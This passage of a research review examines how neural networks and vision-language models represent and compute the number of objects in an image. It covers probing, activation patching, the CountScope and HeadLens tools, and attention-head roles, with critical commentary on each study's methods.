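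A network can also count with few tuned units. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, trained the same kind of network to recognise everyday objects, to count them, or to do both. In a test with 16,000 images, only 0.05% of final-layer units in the counting network were tuned to number, compared with 0.39% in the recognition network. Yet probes read number poorly from every layer of the recognition network. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the counting network spreads information about number across many units.

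Their experiment is also one of the few to compare counting with recognition. Training on both tasks lowered the average F1 score for recognition from 0.492 to 0.404 but raised the score for counting slightly, from 0.572 to 0.591. In the network trained only to count, probes could identify the kind of object in early layers, especially the second, but not in later ones. So a network can lose information about the kind of object when its task doesn't require it. Brandes and colleagues did not remove any units, so they could not tell whether the network trained on both tasks uses the same ones for each.

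The studies that removed units disagree. According to Brandes and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) found that number could be read from an object-recognition network more accurately after the tuned units were excluded. *Much Easier Said than Done* found that removing the highly selective units identified by probes reduces performance only slightly, and only in some cases. By contrast, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) found that removing units tuned to empty images specifically impaired judgements of zero. But the network had no training on number, so the judgements presumably came from an added readout, as in the 2019 study. If so, the result shows which units the readout depends on.

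### Number can depend on other information

Two networks can have equally accurate number probes and still differ in how closely number is tied to other properties. Cho and colleagues compared number with proportion, the share of dots that are white. Three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten, but a smaller number. When number and proportion conflicted like this, a readout used to pick the higher proportion scored 49.9% on the untrained AlexNet and 60.6% on the trained one.

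They then found the directions in activation space along which responses vary with number and those along which they vary with proportion. In all 12 networks they studied, training widened the angle between the two sets. To test whether the angle matters, they removed the proportion directions and measured how much worse a fixed readout of number became, and did the same the other way round:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - VV^\top(x - \mu)$$

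Here $x$ is the activation, the columns of $V$ are the directions to remove, and $\mu$ is the average activation. If each quantity had a single direction and the angle between them were $\theta$, the removal would shrink the number signal to $\sin\theta$ of its original size. The signal would be unchanged at 90 degrees and halved at 30 degrees.

Cho and colleagues also edited the trained networks' activations to change the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction. A wider angle reduced the damage and a narrower one increased it, while the accuracy of newly fitted probes hardly changed. However, Cho and colleagues measured the effect on readouts, not on the networks' own answers. They also did not examine how far number depends on the kind of object, which the same method could test.

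### Patching a vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that reports a number, so they could check whether the information a probe reads also changes the network's answer. They started with a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Besides a vector for each image patch, it has a CLS (short for "classification") token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches and is the only one the output layer reads.

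They gave the network a new output layer with ten options and fine-tuned it on images of 1 to 10 black shapes. They used 100 images for each count and held out a quarter for testing. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three in a row. This weakens the link between number and covered area, since three black patches can be one rectangle or three squares. The network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

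The main experiments used two images, one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square. The network answered "2" for the first and "1" for the second. Huang and Chang copied activations from one run into the same layer of the other, one layer at a time, and measured how the scores for "1" and "2" changed.

| Experiment | Activations copied | Direction | Change in answer | Layers where it works |
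|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rectangle | two-object → one-object | 1 → 2 | Early |
| 2 | The empty patches in the rectangle's place | one-object → two-object | 2 → 1 | Early |
| 3 | The square | two-object → one-object | 1 → 2 | Middle |
| 4 | The square | one-object → two-object | 2 → 1 | Middle |
| 5 | The CLS token | two-object → one-object | 1 → 2 | Final |
| 6 | The CLS token | one-object → two-object | 2 → 1 | Final |

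The first two results are expected, because in early layers a vector still mostly describes its own patch, so copying the rectangle's vectors adds a rectangle. Experiments 3 and 4 are more surprising because the square is the same in both images. By the middle layers, the square's vector must contain something about the rest of the image, and later layers must use it.

Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from a randomly chosen object token, a randomly chosen background token and the CLS token. The probes and the patching disagree at several depths:

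| Layers | Count readable from object tokens? | Does patching them change the answer? | Count readable from CLS token? | Does patching it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Barely | Yes, by adding or removing an object | Barely | No |
| Middle | Weakly, but rising | Yes, even for an object present in both images | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Final | Yes, above 90% | No | Yes | Yes |

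Part of the pattern in the final layers follows from the design, because after the last layer the output depends only on the CLS token, and changing any other token can't affect it. The result is more informative for the layers just before that, where object tokens could still influence the CLS token but apparently don't. The count can also be read very accurately from background tokens in the final layers, so even the vector for an empty patch can contain the total. Patch tokens in a vision transformer can receive information from the CLS token as well as send information to it, so some of this information may be copied from a count the network has already computed.

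The weak probe results in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Each probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patching only had to distinguish one object from two. A token could reliably indicate that another object is present and still be nearly useless for telling seven from eight. The probes also had only 750 training images, and with 768 numbers in each vector, a linear probe can easily fit that many images without learning a rule that works on new ones. More training data might have made the probes more accurate.

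### Partial counts in the middle layers

Huang and Chang also tried images with more objects. In each case below, they copied tokens from an image with more objects into one with fewer. They number the layers from 0 to 11.

| Source image | Target image | Tokens copied | Highest answer after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rectangle, 2 squares | 1 rectangle | Rectangle | 2, at layers 7–8 |
| 1 rectangle, 2 squares | 1 rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
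| 1 rectangle, 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 3, at layers 6–9 |
| 1 rectangle, 3 squares | 1 rectangle | Rectangle | 2, at layers 6–8 |
| 1 rectangle, 3 squares | 1 rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 3, at layers 6–7 |
| 1 rectangle, 3 squares | 1 rectangle | Rectangle and any two squares | Never 4 |

The answer moves towards the source image's count but reaches it in only one of these cases. Huang and Chang take this as further evidence that the middle-layer object tokens contain inaccurate information about the count.

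Their CLS experiments suggest that the patch tokens together still contain the full count. When they copy the CLS token from the two-object image into the one-object run at a middle layer, the answer stays at 1. So the patch tokens as a group, not the CLS token, determine the answer at that depth, even though a probe can already read the count from the CLS token. Copying one or two object tokens may fall short because the others, including the background tokens, still carry information from the target image.

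Huang and Chang suggest an explanation based on attention, which they call preliminary. In the middle layers, attention may copy partial information from the object tokens into the CLS token, but what later layers add would outweigh it. By the final layers, attention no longer passes information from the patches to the CLS token, so only the CLS token matters. Huang and Chang did not measure or disable the attention heads that would do this copying.

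The experiments showed the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images, but used only one trained checkpoint. The shapes always lined up with the image patches, so no patch contained parts of two objects. The experiments also didn't test classification alongside counting, although the network had originally learned to classify. A matching test of recognition could use two squares and two rectangles, which differ in shape but not in number, and patch the same tokens at the same layers.

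The final-layer result doesn't directly apply to VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5, whose decoder uses the patch vectors. Patch tokens that don't affect a classifier's answer could therefore be the decoder's main source of information about the image, which is why patching experiments on complete VLMs matter.

### Decodable information in other networks

A model may not use information that a probe can read from it, and a token that changes the answer may carry only part of that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example of an unused count in small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read the depth (the number of brackets still open), the distance to the matching bracket, and the identity of the most recent open bracket. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance,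 but blocking attention to the matching bracket made performance collapse. The interventions differed in kind, so their effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect for depth is still informative.

A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

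High probe accuracy at every layer also does not help to locate a function. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, could tell two kinds of task apart at every layer, while interventions took effect around layer 5. The probe could succeed using surface features such as the words "True" and "False".

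Sometimes a network does use what a probe reads, as with the black-stone tokens in the small VLM that Pang and colleagues trained.

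## Swapping activations between images with different counts

Activation patching in a complete VLM can show which tokens the answer depends on at each layer. Che and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 100 pairs of black-dot images. For example, they copied activations from a five-dot image into the model's run on a three-dot image with the same layout. The overwrite rate is the share of pairs in which patching changes the answer from the shown image's count to the source image's count, here from "3" to "5".

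They repeated the swap at every layer for six groups of tokens, including the image tokens, the user's question and the last prompt token, which marks the start of the model's turn. They also applied the logit lens to the vector that produces the answer. They prompted the model for a number only, so the first word it writes is its count.

| Decoder layers (of 28) | Result in Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|
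| Before 15 | Swapping the image tokens has a strong, steady effect on the answer |
| 15–22 | The image tokens lose influence and the last prompt token gains it |
| 23 | The last prompt token's influence peaks |
| 19–26 | The correct number enters the logit lens's top ten words |
| 27–28 | The correct number ranks first |

Swapping every image token before the first layer would amount to showing the model the other picture, so the high overwrite rate in the early layers is expected and doesn't mean that the model has counted anything yet. The last prompt token's influence in the final layers is also expected, because the output layer reads the first word of the answer from that token alone. The depth at which influence shifts from the image tokens to the last token is more informative, and so is the negligible effect of swapping the question's tokens. Those tokens come after the image and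 could collect the count and pass it to the last token, but apparently they don't.

In InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, influence over the answer also shifts from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens lose influence but the last prompt token doesn't gain it. Che and colleagues suggest that this model's counting circuit is underdeveloped and that the count passes straight to the generated tokens. Tokenization may also explain the difference. LLaVA-1.5's language model usually splits a number into a space token and a digit, so the digit would depend on the space token that the model has just written. The model also counts only 24% of these dot images correctly, which leaves few pairs in which the answer could change from one correct count to another.

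These pairs differ only in number, so the experiment doesn't compare counting with recognition. The handover may be how a VLM answers any short question about a picture. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a similar process for objects, in which the last token gathers information from all the tokens before it through attention in the intermediate layers.

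Another limitation is that each dot fits within a single token, so the count equals the number of occupied patches, as Che, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in a follow-up, *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*. They trained small vision transformers on discs and tested a linear readout after each pass through the data. The readout first got every count right after one pass when the discs were centred in patches, after nine when they were placed at random, and after 14 when they straddled patch edges. The handover in Qwen2.5-VL-7B may therefore involve a number of occupied tokens, which a model can compute without identifying which patches belong to the same object.

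### Moving one activation into a simple question

Hasani and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, wanted to read the number in individual tokens. They found the logit lens too noisy for this and built a tool called CountScope. For an image of five stars, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and save the activations of one star's token.
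2. Prepare a simple second prompt, with a placeholder object and a question about how many there are.
3. Run the second prompt, but overwrite the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
4. Record the probability that the model gives to each number.

If the token contained information only about its own star, the model should answer "1". A high probability for "5" means the token also contained the total.

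CountScope has features of both a probe and an intervention. It needs no classifier trained on labelled counts, because the model's own layers turn the activation into a number. A successful reading shows that the model can use the information, but not that it relies on that token when it counts the original image, because the second prompt offers no other source for a number. Swaps between complete images are better evidence of such reliance.

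To score their swaps, Hasani and colleagues define causal influence (CI). Let $r'$ be the model's answer before the swap and $\tilde{r}$ the answer that a hypothesis predicts after it. With $P_0$ and $P_*$ for the probabilities before and after,

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(P_*(\tilde{r}) - P_0(\tilde{r})\bigr) + \bigl(P_0(r') - P_*(r')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If the probability of "3" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "5" rises from 0 to 0.8, the score is 0.8. However, a swap that only disrupts the original answer, lowering the probability of "3" from 0.9 to 0 without making "5" more likely, still scores 0.45. Interpreting a middling score therefore requires checking the probability of the predicted answer.

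Their broadest test set groups of activations to zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zeroing the image tokens lowered the probability of the correct count by 0.65 on average, while zeroing the question tokens lowered it by 0.05. When they swapped activations between images with different counts, the score was 0.57 for the image tokens and 0.03 for the question tokens. The question tokens can't have included the last prompt token, since the model has to produce its answer from there, so these results agree with Che and colleagues' findings. The 0.65 drop is weak evidence about counting in particular, because a model with no image tokens couldn't name the objects either.

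The effect of erasing the image also shrank as the number of objects grew, from 0.95 for one object to 0.45 for nine. This is probably because the model gave the correct answer a lower probability to begin with when there were more objects, not because the image mattered less. If that probability starts at 0.5, erasing the image can lower it by at most 0.5.

### Count signals in the background

One might expect to find the count in the tokens that cover objects. Hasani and colleagues moved either object patches or background patches into CountScope and recorded the average probability of the correct total:

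| Image size, in patches | Object patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

As in Huang and Chang's vision transformer, the vector for a blank patch can contain the total number of objects. The background gives its strongest signal when it covers much of the image, perhaps partly because more tokens then supply that signal. For example, an image of 10 by 10 patches with five objects has 95 background patches. The background's signal is stronger than the objects' in the decoder's early layers, but weaker in the deeper ones.

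This spread also appears in tasks other than counting. In *Where To Look?* (2026), Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh traced which image tokens drive the answers of several VLMs and found that tokens with strong causal effects often lie outside the region the question is about. For object recognition, the evidence points more towards the objects' own tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), removing an object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, hurt identification more than removing 40 random tokens or 40 chosen by a gradient method.

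CountScope tests what information a token can supply, while removal tests what information the model needs, so these experiments don't support the conclusion that object tokens hold the object's kind and background tokens hold the count. Removal would also be an awkward way to test counting, because removing an object's tokens leaves one fewer object to count.

### A running count that continues after a swap

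A decoder token can use information only from earlier tokens, and the image tokens are ordered from left to right and top to bottom. The third object's token can therefore collect information about three objects before the model reaches the fourth. Hasani and colleagues used CountScope to test whether each object's token contains that object's position in this order. The table gives the probability of the matching number.

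| Position of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word in a list (text model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical shapes in an image | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Objects in real photographs | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The pattern is clear in text but much less clear in images. Among the synthetic shapes, the fourth object's token favours "5" (0.49) over "4". The encoder has already mixed information about the whole image into every patch, which may explain this. In the photographs, the readings for later objects tend to be too low, with the fourth object most often yielding "3" and the fifth "4".

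To find out whether the model builds on these running counts, Hasani and colleagues took the last $k$ objects from one image and put their activations in place of the first $k$ objects in another. If the count simply continues from the moved objects, the answer should be

$$\tilde{r} = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

Suppose the source image has five objects, the target has four, and $k$ is 2. The moved objects stand for "4" and "5", and the two remaining objects become "6" and "7", so the model should answer 7. A model that added up separate objects would still answer 4, because the target still has four objects.

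Hasani and colleagues report that, with the question after the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.24 when they moved the activations for one object, 0.49 for two and 0.54 for three. The probability of the original answer was 0.56, 0.38 and 0.27, respectively. InternVL3.5 behaved similarly. So the count often continues, but in these two models the predicted answer gets only about half the probability even when two or three objects are moved.

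A related swap had a larger effect. Hasani and colleagues replaced the last object in an image with the last object from another. When the donor image had more objects, the answer tended to follow the donor. When it had fewer, the answer tended to drop by one, as if the model now relied on the second-to-last object. They conclude that the model reports the highest running count it can find:

$$\tilde{r} = \max(N_{\text{source}},\, N_{\text{target}} - k)$$

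For $k = 1$ and the question after the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave this answer a probability of 0.64. This is better evidence than CountScope alone that the model uses the object tokens, because the rest of the image is still present and conflicts with them. The result is also in tension with the background result. If the model relied heavily on background patches that contain the total, swapping in the last object from a smaller set shouldn't lower the answer.

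The swapped activations may encode more than a count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes similar swaps in text models that work through a list of records. Moving the state from a later record made Qwen skip ahead in 24 of 30 cases, and moving the state from an earlier one made it repeat a record in 29 of 30. But the moved activations contained the record's content as well as the model's progress through the list, and progress can vary with order and position. The same problem arises in images, where the fifth object in reading order is usually lower than the first, so its token may encode its height in the image as well as its place in the count.

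### Separate counts for each kind, in a shared code

Two of Hasani and colleagues' results are relevant to object recognition. In images with several kinds of shape, CountScope gave a higher probability to the number of shapes of a token's own kind than to the total. With two circles and three stars, it would give "3" a higher probability than "5" for the stars' tokens. The model also keeps separate counts for text lists. After two apples, three oranges and four peaches, it holds counts of 2, 3 and 4 instead of one count of 9.

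This ties counting to classification, because a token can't contain "third star" unless the network has worked out which earlier objects were stars. That is the matching step in the formal definition of counting. A model that lost its information about kind should therefore lose these separate counts too. Because the image comes before the question, the model can do the matching without knowing which kind the user will ask about. It could also do so without using the word "star", by detecting that two shapes share an outline or a colour.

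The model may also distinguish objects more easily when they are of different kinds. When counting all the objects in an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 76.2% of images in which every shape was different and 41.7% of those with identical shapes. This pattern does not hold for every model. In the tests by El-Shangiti and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B did better with identical shapes, and InternVL3.5 scored above 90% on both types of image.

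The other result concerns the form in which the model stores the number. Hasani and colleagues averaged the activations of items at each position across kinds. The difference between two averages gives a vector that should turn one count into another:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\mu_j - \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation at position $i$. Adding $\mu_6 - \mu_3$ to the third apple in a list should make it behave like the sixth. Vectors estimated from lists of fruit produced the intended answer for lists of animals 68% of the time on average, from 54% for a shift of one to 81% for a shift of four. They would be useless for animals if the network stored "third apple" and "third dog" as unrelated facts.

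That transfer test used text only. For images, Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors over different kinds of shape and report scores of 0.47, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.25 for shifts of one to four. So a shared number vector works to some extent in a VLM, but they don't show that a vector estimated from circles alone would work on stars.

These results are compatible because an object's kind can determine whether the model counts it, while the model encodes the count in much the same way whatever the objects are. If that is right, removing the number directions should impair counting but not naming, and removing information about kind should impair both. Hasani and colleagues tested neither prediction, because they didn't ask the model to name an object after changing its number.

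### Where a count forms and where it moves

Hasani and colleagues also tested how many layers the model needs before a count appears. They copied activations from an image of nine objects into CountScope only up to a chosen layer, and the model computed the remaining layers. Small numbers became readable from about layer 5, and larger ones at progressively later layers, up to about layer 16.

This need not conflict with the handover at layers 15 to 22 in the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the two experiments measure different events. CountScope detects when an object's token contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce a number. Visual activation patching detects when the answer stops depending on the image tokens because the last prompt token already contains the necessary information. Together, the results suggest that the count forms in the image tokens by about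 layer 16, reaches the last prompt token between layers 15 and 22, and becomes recognisable as a word between layers 19 and 26.

The count probe that Che and colleagues trained on object tokens improved sharply only from layer 15. That also makes sense, because a probe reads a layer's activations directly, while CountScope also uses the processing in all later layers. The number vectors are harder to reconcile with the timing of the handover, because Hasani and colleagues added them at layers 21 to 26, when most of it is over. Layers 21 and 22 still fall within the handover, so they may account for much of the effect, but Hasani and colleagues didn't test layers individually.

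Hasani and colleagues think that larger counts are harder because they need more layers. The follow-up by Che and colleagues offers another explanation, based on how attention averages. Suppose a head looks over $M$ image tokens, of which $n$ show an object, and gives each object token $r$ times the weight of a background token. The share of its attention on objects is

$$A(n) = \frac{nr}{M + n(r-1)}$$

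With 144 tokens and $r = 10$, going from three objects to four raises the share from 17.5% to 22.2%, a gain of 4.7 points, while going from nine to ten raises it from 40.0% to 42.7%, a gain of 2.7 points. The head's outputs for neighbouring counts are therefore more similar when the counts are large, and a small disturbance can cause one count to be mistaken for the other. The derivation assumes that all object tokens are identical, which is false if each one holds a different running count.

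### Models that point before they count

In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) used patching to compare two ways of counting. They fine-tuned four models on images of one to nine shapes, training one version of each to give the count directly and another to write the grid coordinates of every target before the count. They built 5,184 pairs of images that showed the same kind of object in different numbers, swapped all the image tokens at one layer, and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer.

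In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image tokens stopped affecting the answer at around layers 18 to 22, close to the range that Che and colleagues found. When the model counted directly, this change was gradual, and the layer where it happened depended on the number of objects. When the model pointed to the objects first, the change happened at about the same layer for any number. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and InternVL3.5 showed similar patterns at different layers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was an exception, because even when it counted directly, the change happened at nearly the same layer for all counts above one.

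When Alghisi and colleagues blacked out the image but supplied the correct coordinates, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. When they deleted one coordinate, it fell by 82 to 94 points. The models were counting the written coordinates, so swapping the image tokens probably changed the answer by changing which coordinates they wrote. This explanation is simpler than the one Alghisi and colleagues suggest, which is that pointing leads the model to gather visual information about the count into a more stable form. If so, the transition shows where a model reads off an object's location, and there is little reason for that to take more layers when the image has more objects.

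The pointing models also show that a model can locate objects correctly and still miscount them. On images with 10 to 18 objects, more than it had seen in fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a fully correct set of coordinates 88% of the time, but its final number matched the number of coordinates in only 49% of cases. Counting the coordinates with a program gave 95% accuracy, compared with 46% for the model's own answer. Every object in these images was a target, so finding them took little recognition. The experiment therefore separates locating from tallying but does not test naming.

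### Dividing the image into regions

If running counts become unreliable as they grow, a model should do better when no single count has to go very high. Hasani and colleagues tested this by drawing lines that divided each image into four regions. For images with 10 to 20 objects, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%, compared with 15.3% when they asked the model to reason in words about the undivided image. In CountScope readings from the last three regions, the probability of the correct count rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which fits the idea that the count restarts at each line.

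Because the running count restarts in each region, the model has to add the regional counts together to get the total. If 16 objects were spread evenly over four regions and the model reported its highest running count, it would answer 4 instead of 16. None of these experiments shows where in the model that addition happens.

The restart at a line also complicates the evidence that the model keeps a separate count for each kind of object. Hasani and colleagues grouped objects of the same kind together, so a change of shape may have restarted the count by marking a boundary, as a line did. In their text lists, for two apples, then three oranges, then four more apples, the final apple count was 4 instead of 6, although a single intervening item didn't cause a restart. Images with the kinds mixed throughout would show whether the model tracks each kind or restarts at every visible break.

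## Attention heads for counting and for recognition

Swapping a whole layer's activations can show when the count reaches the last prompt token, but not which of the layer's attention heads move it there. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the patching on the same 100 pairs of dot images, swapping the output of one head at a time for all 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's decoder. A head's importance score is how much swapping its output changes the scores the model gives to the answer words. Forty-three heads (5.5%) passed their threshold of 0.05.

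The exact count of 43 heads is a bit doubtful. In the published ranking, the top head scores 0.801 and the twentieth scores 0.054, so the other 23 would all have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. According to its caption, the ranking uses scores from ablation instead of patching, which may explain the mismatch.

The search may also miss heads that counting depends on. The two images in a pair differ only in number, so patching can only find heads whose output changes with number. A head that helps the model recognise the dots as dots gives much the same output for both images, so swapping that output has little effect.

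### Reading one head's output as words

An importance score doesn't reveal what a head contributes, so Che and colleagues built HeadLens, a version of the logit lens for single heads. In this model, a head produces 128 numbers for each token. The layer lays the outputs of its 28 heads end to end, which gives 3,584 numbers, and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_O$. HeadLens works as follows:

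1. Keep the 128 numbers from head $i$ and set all the others to zero. Call the result $\tilde{h}_i$.
2. Multiply it by $W_O$. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the layer's full attention output is a sum over heads:

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{28} \tilde{h}_i\Bigr) W_O = \sum_{i=1}^{28} \tilde{h}_i W_O$$

The term $\tilde{h}_i W_O$ is exactly what head $i$ adds to the residual stream.

3. Apply a translator, $T(z) = Az + b$, which converts the layer's output into the form that the model's output layer expects.
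4. Normalise the result, pass it through the output layer and list the ten highest-scoring words.

Only the translator needs training. Che and colleagues train one per layer on the attention output of all 28 heads together, so that the resulting word probabilities match the model's final ones.

An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translator for each head and skips $W_O$. Che and colleagues object that this pushes every translator to reproduce the model's answer, even for heads that don't contribute to it. On images of coloured polygons, the top word from AttentionLens matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time, averaged across all heads, compared with 15.7% for HeadLens. If only about one head in twenty matters for counting, the lower figure is more believable. Both methods pick out heads 24 to 26 in layer 26. HeadLens is also about 60 times faster because it trains 28 translators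 instead of 784.

HeadLens has a milder form of the same problem. In this comparison the translators were fitted to images whose answer is always a number, so the constant $b$ could favour number words regardless of what the head contributes. Normalising also discards the vector's length, so a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can still give a clear reading. HeadLens changes nothing in the model, although Che and colleagues describe it as measuring a head's causal contribution. The causal evidence comes from the importance scores.

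### Four kinds of head

Che and colleagues sort the heads by importance, by where they attend, and by the words HeadLens gives for each one. In the table, L26H26 means head 26 in layer 26.

| Head | Importance | Attention on image | Share of image attention on dots | HeadLens top word is the right count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 55% |
| L26H25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 2.3% | 77% |
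| L18H10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 12.9% | 3% |
| L16H1 | 0.393 | 90.3% | 26.0% | 0% |
| L22H13 | 0.289 | 53.8% | 9.4% | 48% |
| L22H8 | 0.198 | 70.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| L19H23 | 0.154 | 53.5% | 10.7% | 14% |

Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, move information from the image tokens into the text part of the sequence. The main example is L19H23. Counting aggregation heads come later and work mainly with information that earlier layers have already moved. Their main example, L26H26, hardly attends to the image. In the example that Che and colleagues illustrate, the top word for both L19H23 and L26H26 is the Chinese character for "three". The top word for another head, L26H25, is right about as often as the whole model's answer (77% against 76%).

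Each image has 144 tokens and an average of 5.5 dots, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the image would put about 3.8% of it on dots. L19H23 puts nearly three times that share on them, but almost 90% of its image attention still goes elsewhere. L22H8 attends heavily to the image but gives the dots less than an even share. That would make sense if it reads the total from background tokens, where Hasani and colleagues found a strong count signal, but nobody has tested this.

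The paper defines routing heads in two ways. In the main text, they have high importance, high image attention and many number words among their top ten. In the appendix, they put more than half of their attention on the image but "do not directly encode numerical information", while aggregation heads are those whose top word is right more than 10% of the time. L19H23 and L22H13 both meet both of the appendix's numerical thresholds. By the rounded figures for the top 20 heads, seven meet only the routing threshold, seven only the aggregation threshold, two both and four neither. Che and colleagues add that they combined several measures in practice. The labels describe the extremes reasonably well, but heads seem to vary gradually between them.

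Visual grounding heads are the most relevant to recognition, and the evidence for their role in counting is the weakest. They attend to the objects and produce words for colours and shapes. They are mostly in layer 1, but none of the 20 most important heads is in a layer before 16. The dot pairs couldn't have revealed grounding heads anyway, because the dots have the same colour and shape in both images.

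The last type, awareness heads, has only two members. HeadLens gives "1" for L26H8 whenever the image contains any object. For L23H19, it gives words such as "unnecessary" when there is one dot, digits for larger numbers, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" as the number grows. Che and colleagues interpret this as an estimate of difficulty, but difficulty rises with number in these images, so the head may respond only to number. Blurring the dots while keeping their number fixed would help separate the two. The reported accuracy of L23H19's top word is also inconsistent, at 32.9% in the main text and 17% in the ranking.

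Number words are an imperfect sign of counting. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) labelled heads in CLIP's image encoder by finding the descriptions that best explain how each head's output varies. It labelled one head "Counting" and others "Objects" and "Animals". The descriptions for the counting head include "Image with six subjects" but also "An image of the number 3", so the head may respond to printed numerals as well as to quantity. *Head Pursuit* (2025) similarly found that disrupting heads in LLaVA selected for reading handwritten digits or house numbers also hurt traffic sign recognition. An easy test of L19H23 would be to compare its responses to an image of three dogs and an image of a printed "3".

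High attention to the image also does not always identify the heads a model needs for recognition. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) chose sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of an image. They then blocked those heads' attention to the image while the model identified the subject of a photograph. When they chose heads by attention from the last prompt token, blocking them hurt performance no more than blocking random heads from the same layers.

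Che and colleagues ran one practical test of their list. After fine-tuning the model to count, they sharpened the attention of the routing and aggregation heads. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.8% on generated pictures of animals, cars and people, and from 63.3% to 64.2% on photographs. The first gain is about four or five images in a test set of 180, and they don't report the effect of sharpening randomly chosen heads.

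### How many heads the tasks share

To compare counting with other abilities, Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over a dataset and listed the 20 heads whose ablation most lowered the model's score for the correct answer. They made such lists for counting, naming colours and shapes, judging spatial relations, answering general questions about images, and visual mathematics. They compared any two lists, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

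$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 20 share $s$ heads, they contain $40 - s$ different heads in total, so $J = s/(40 - s)$. A similarity of one third therefore means 10 shared heads, which is half of each list. Two random lists drawn from all 784 heads would share $20 \times 20/784$, or about 0.5, heads on average.

Che and colleagues report that counting shares "> 33% of its critical heads" with tasks that involve a lot of reasoning. That is more than 10 heads out of 20 if the figure is a Jaccard similarity, or about seven if it is a share of the list. Both counts are far above 0.5. Colour naming overlaps very little with the other tasks, and they conclude that it relies on perception alone.

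However, 0.5 is a very weak baseline. Some heads probably help with almost any question about a picture, for example by carrying visual information to the last token. Suppose there were 43 such heads and each task's list were a random 20 of them. Two lists would then share 9.3 heads on average, even if counting had no special connection to reasoning.

The low overlap for colour suggests that no such pool serves every task, but it could also be due to noise. If naming a colour is so easy that removing any one head barely matters, the top 20 will be partly random and will overlap little with any other list. Ranking the heads separately on each half of the colour images would test this. Kadir and Sonntag ran this check on their own attention-based rankings, and the two halves shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. When they changed the type of question, from describing a numbered panel to finding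 a named object, a median of only 55 remained, which is a Jaccard similarity of 0.38. Changing what the prompt asks for can therefore produce about as much turnover as Che and colleagues found between counting and reasoning.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, come closer to the comparison this topic needs. They compared recognising an everyday object with locating it, meaning giving the coordinates of a box around it. They took photographs and made copies in which the object had been painted out. For each head in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, they copied its activations from the original image into the run on the edited one and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

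$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A value of 1 means a single head restored the whole difference.

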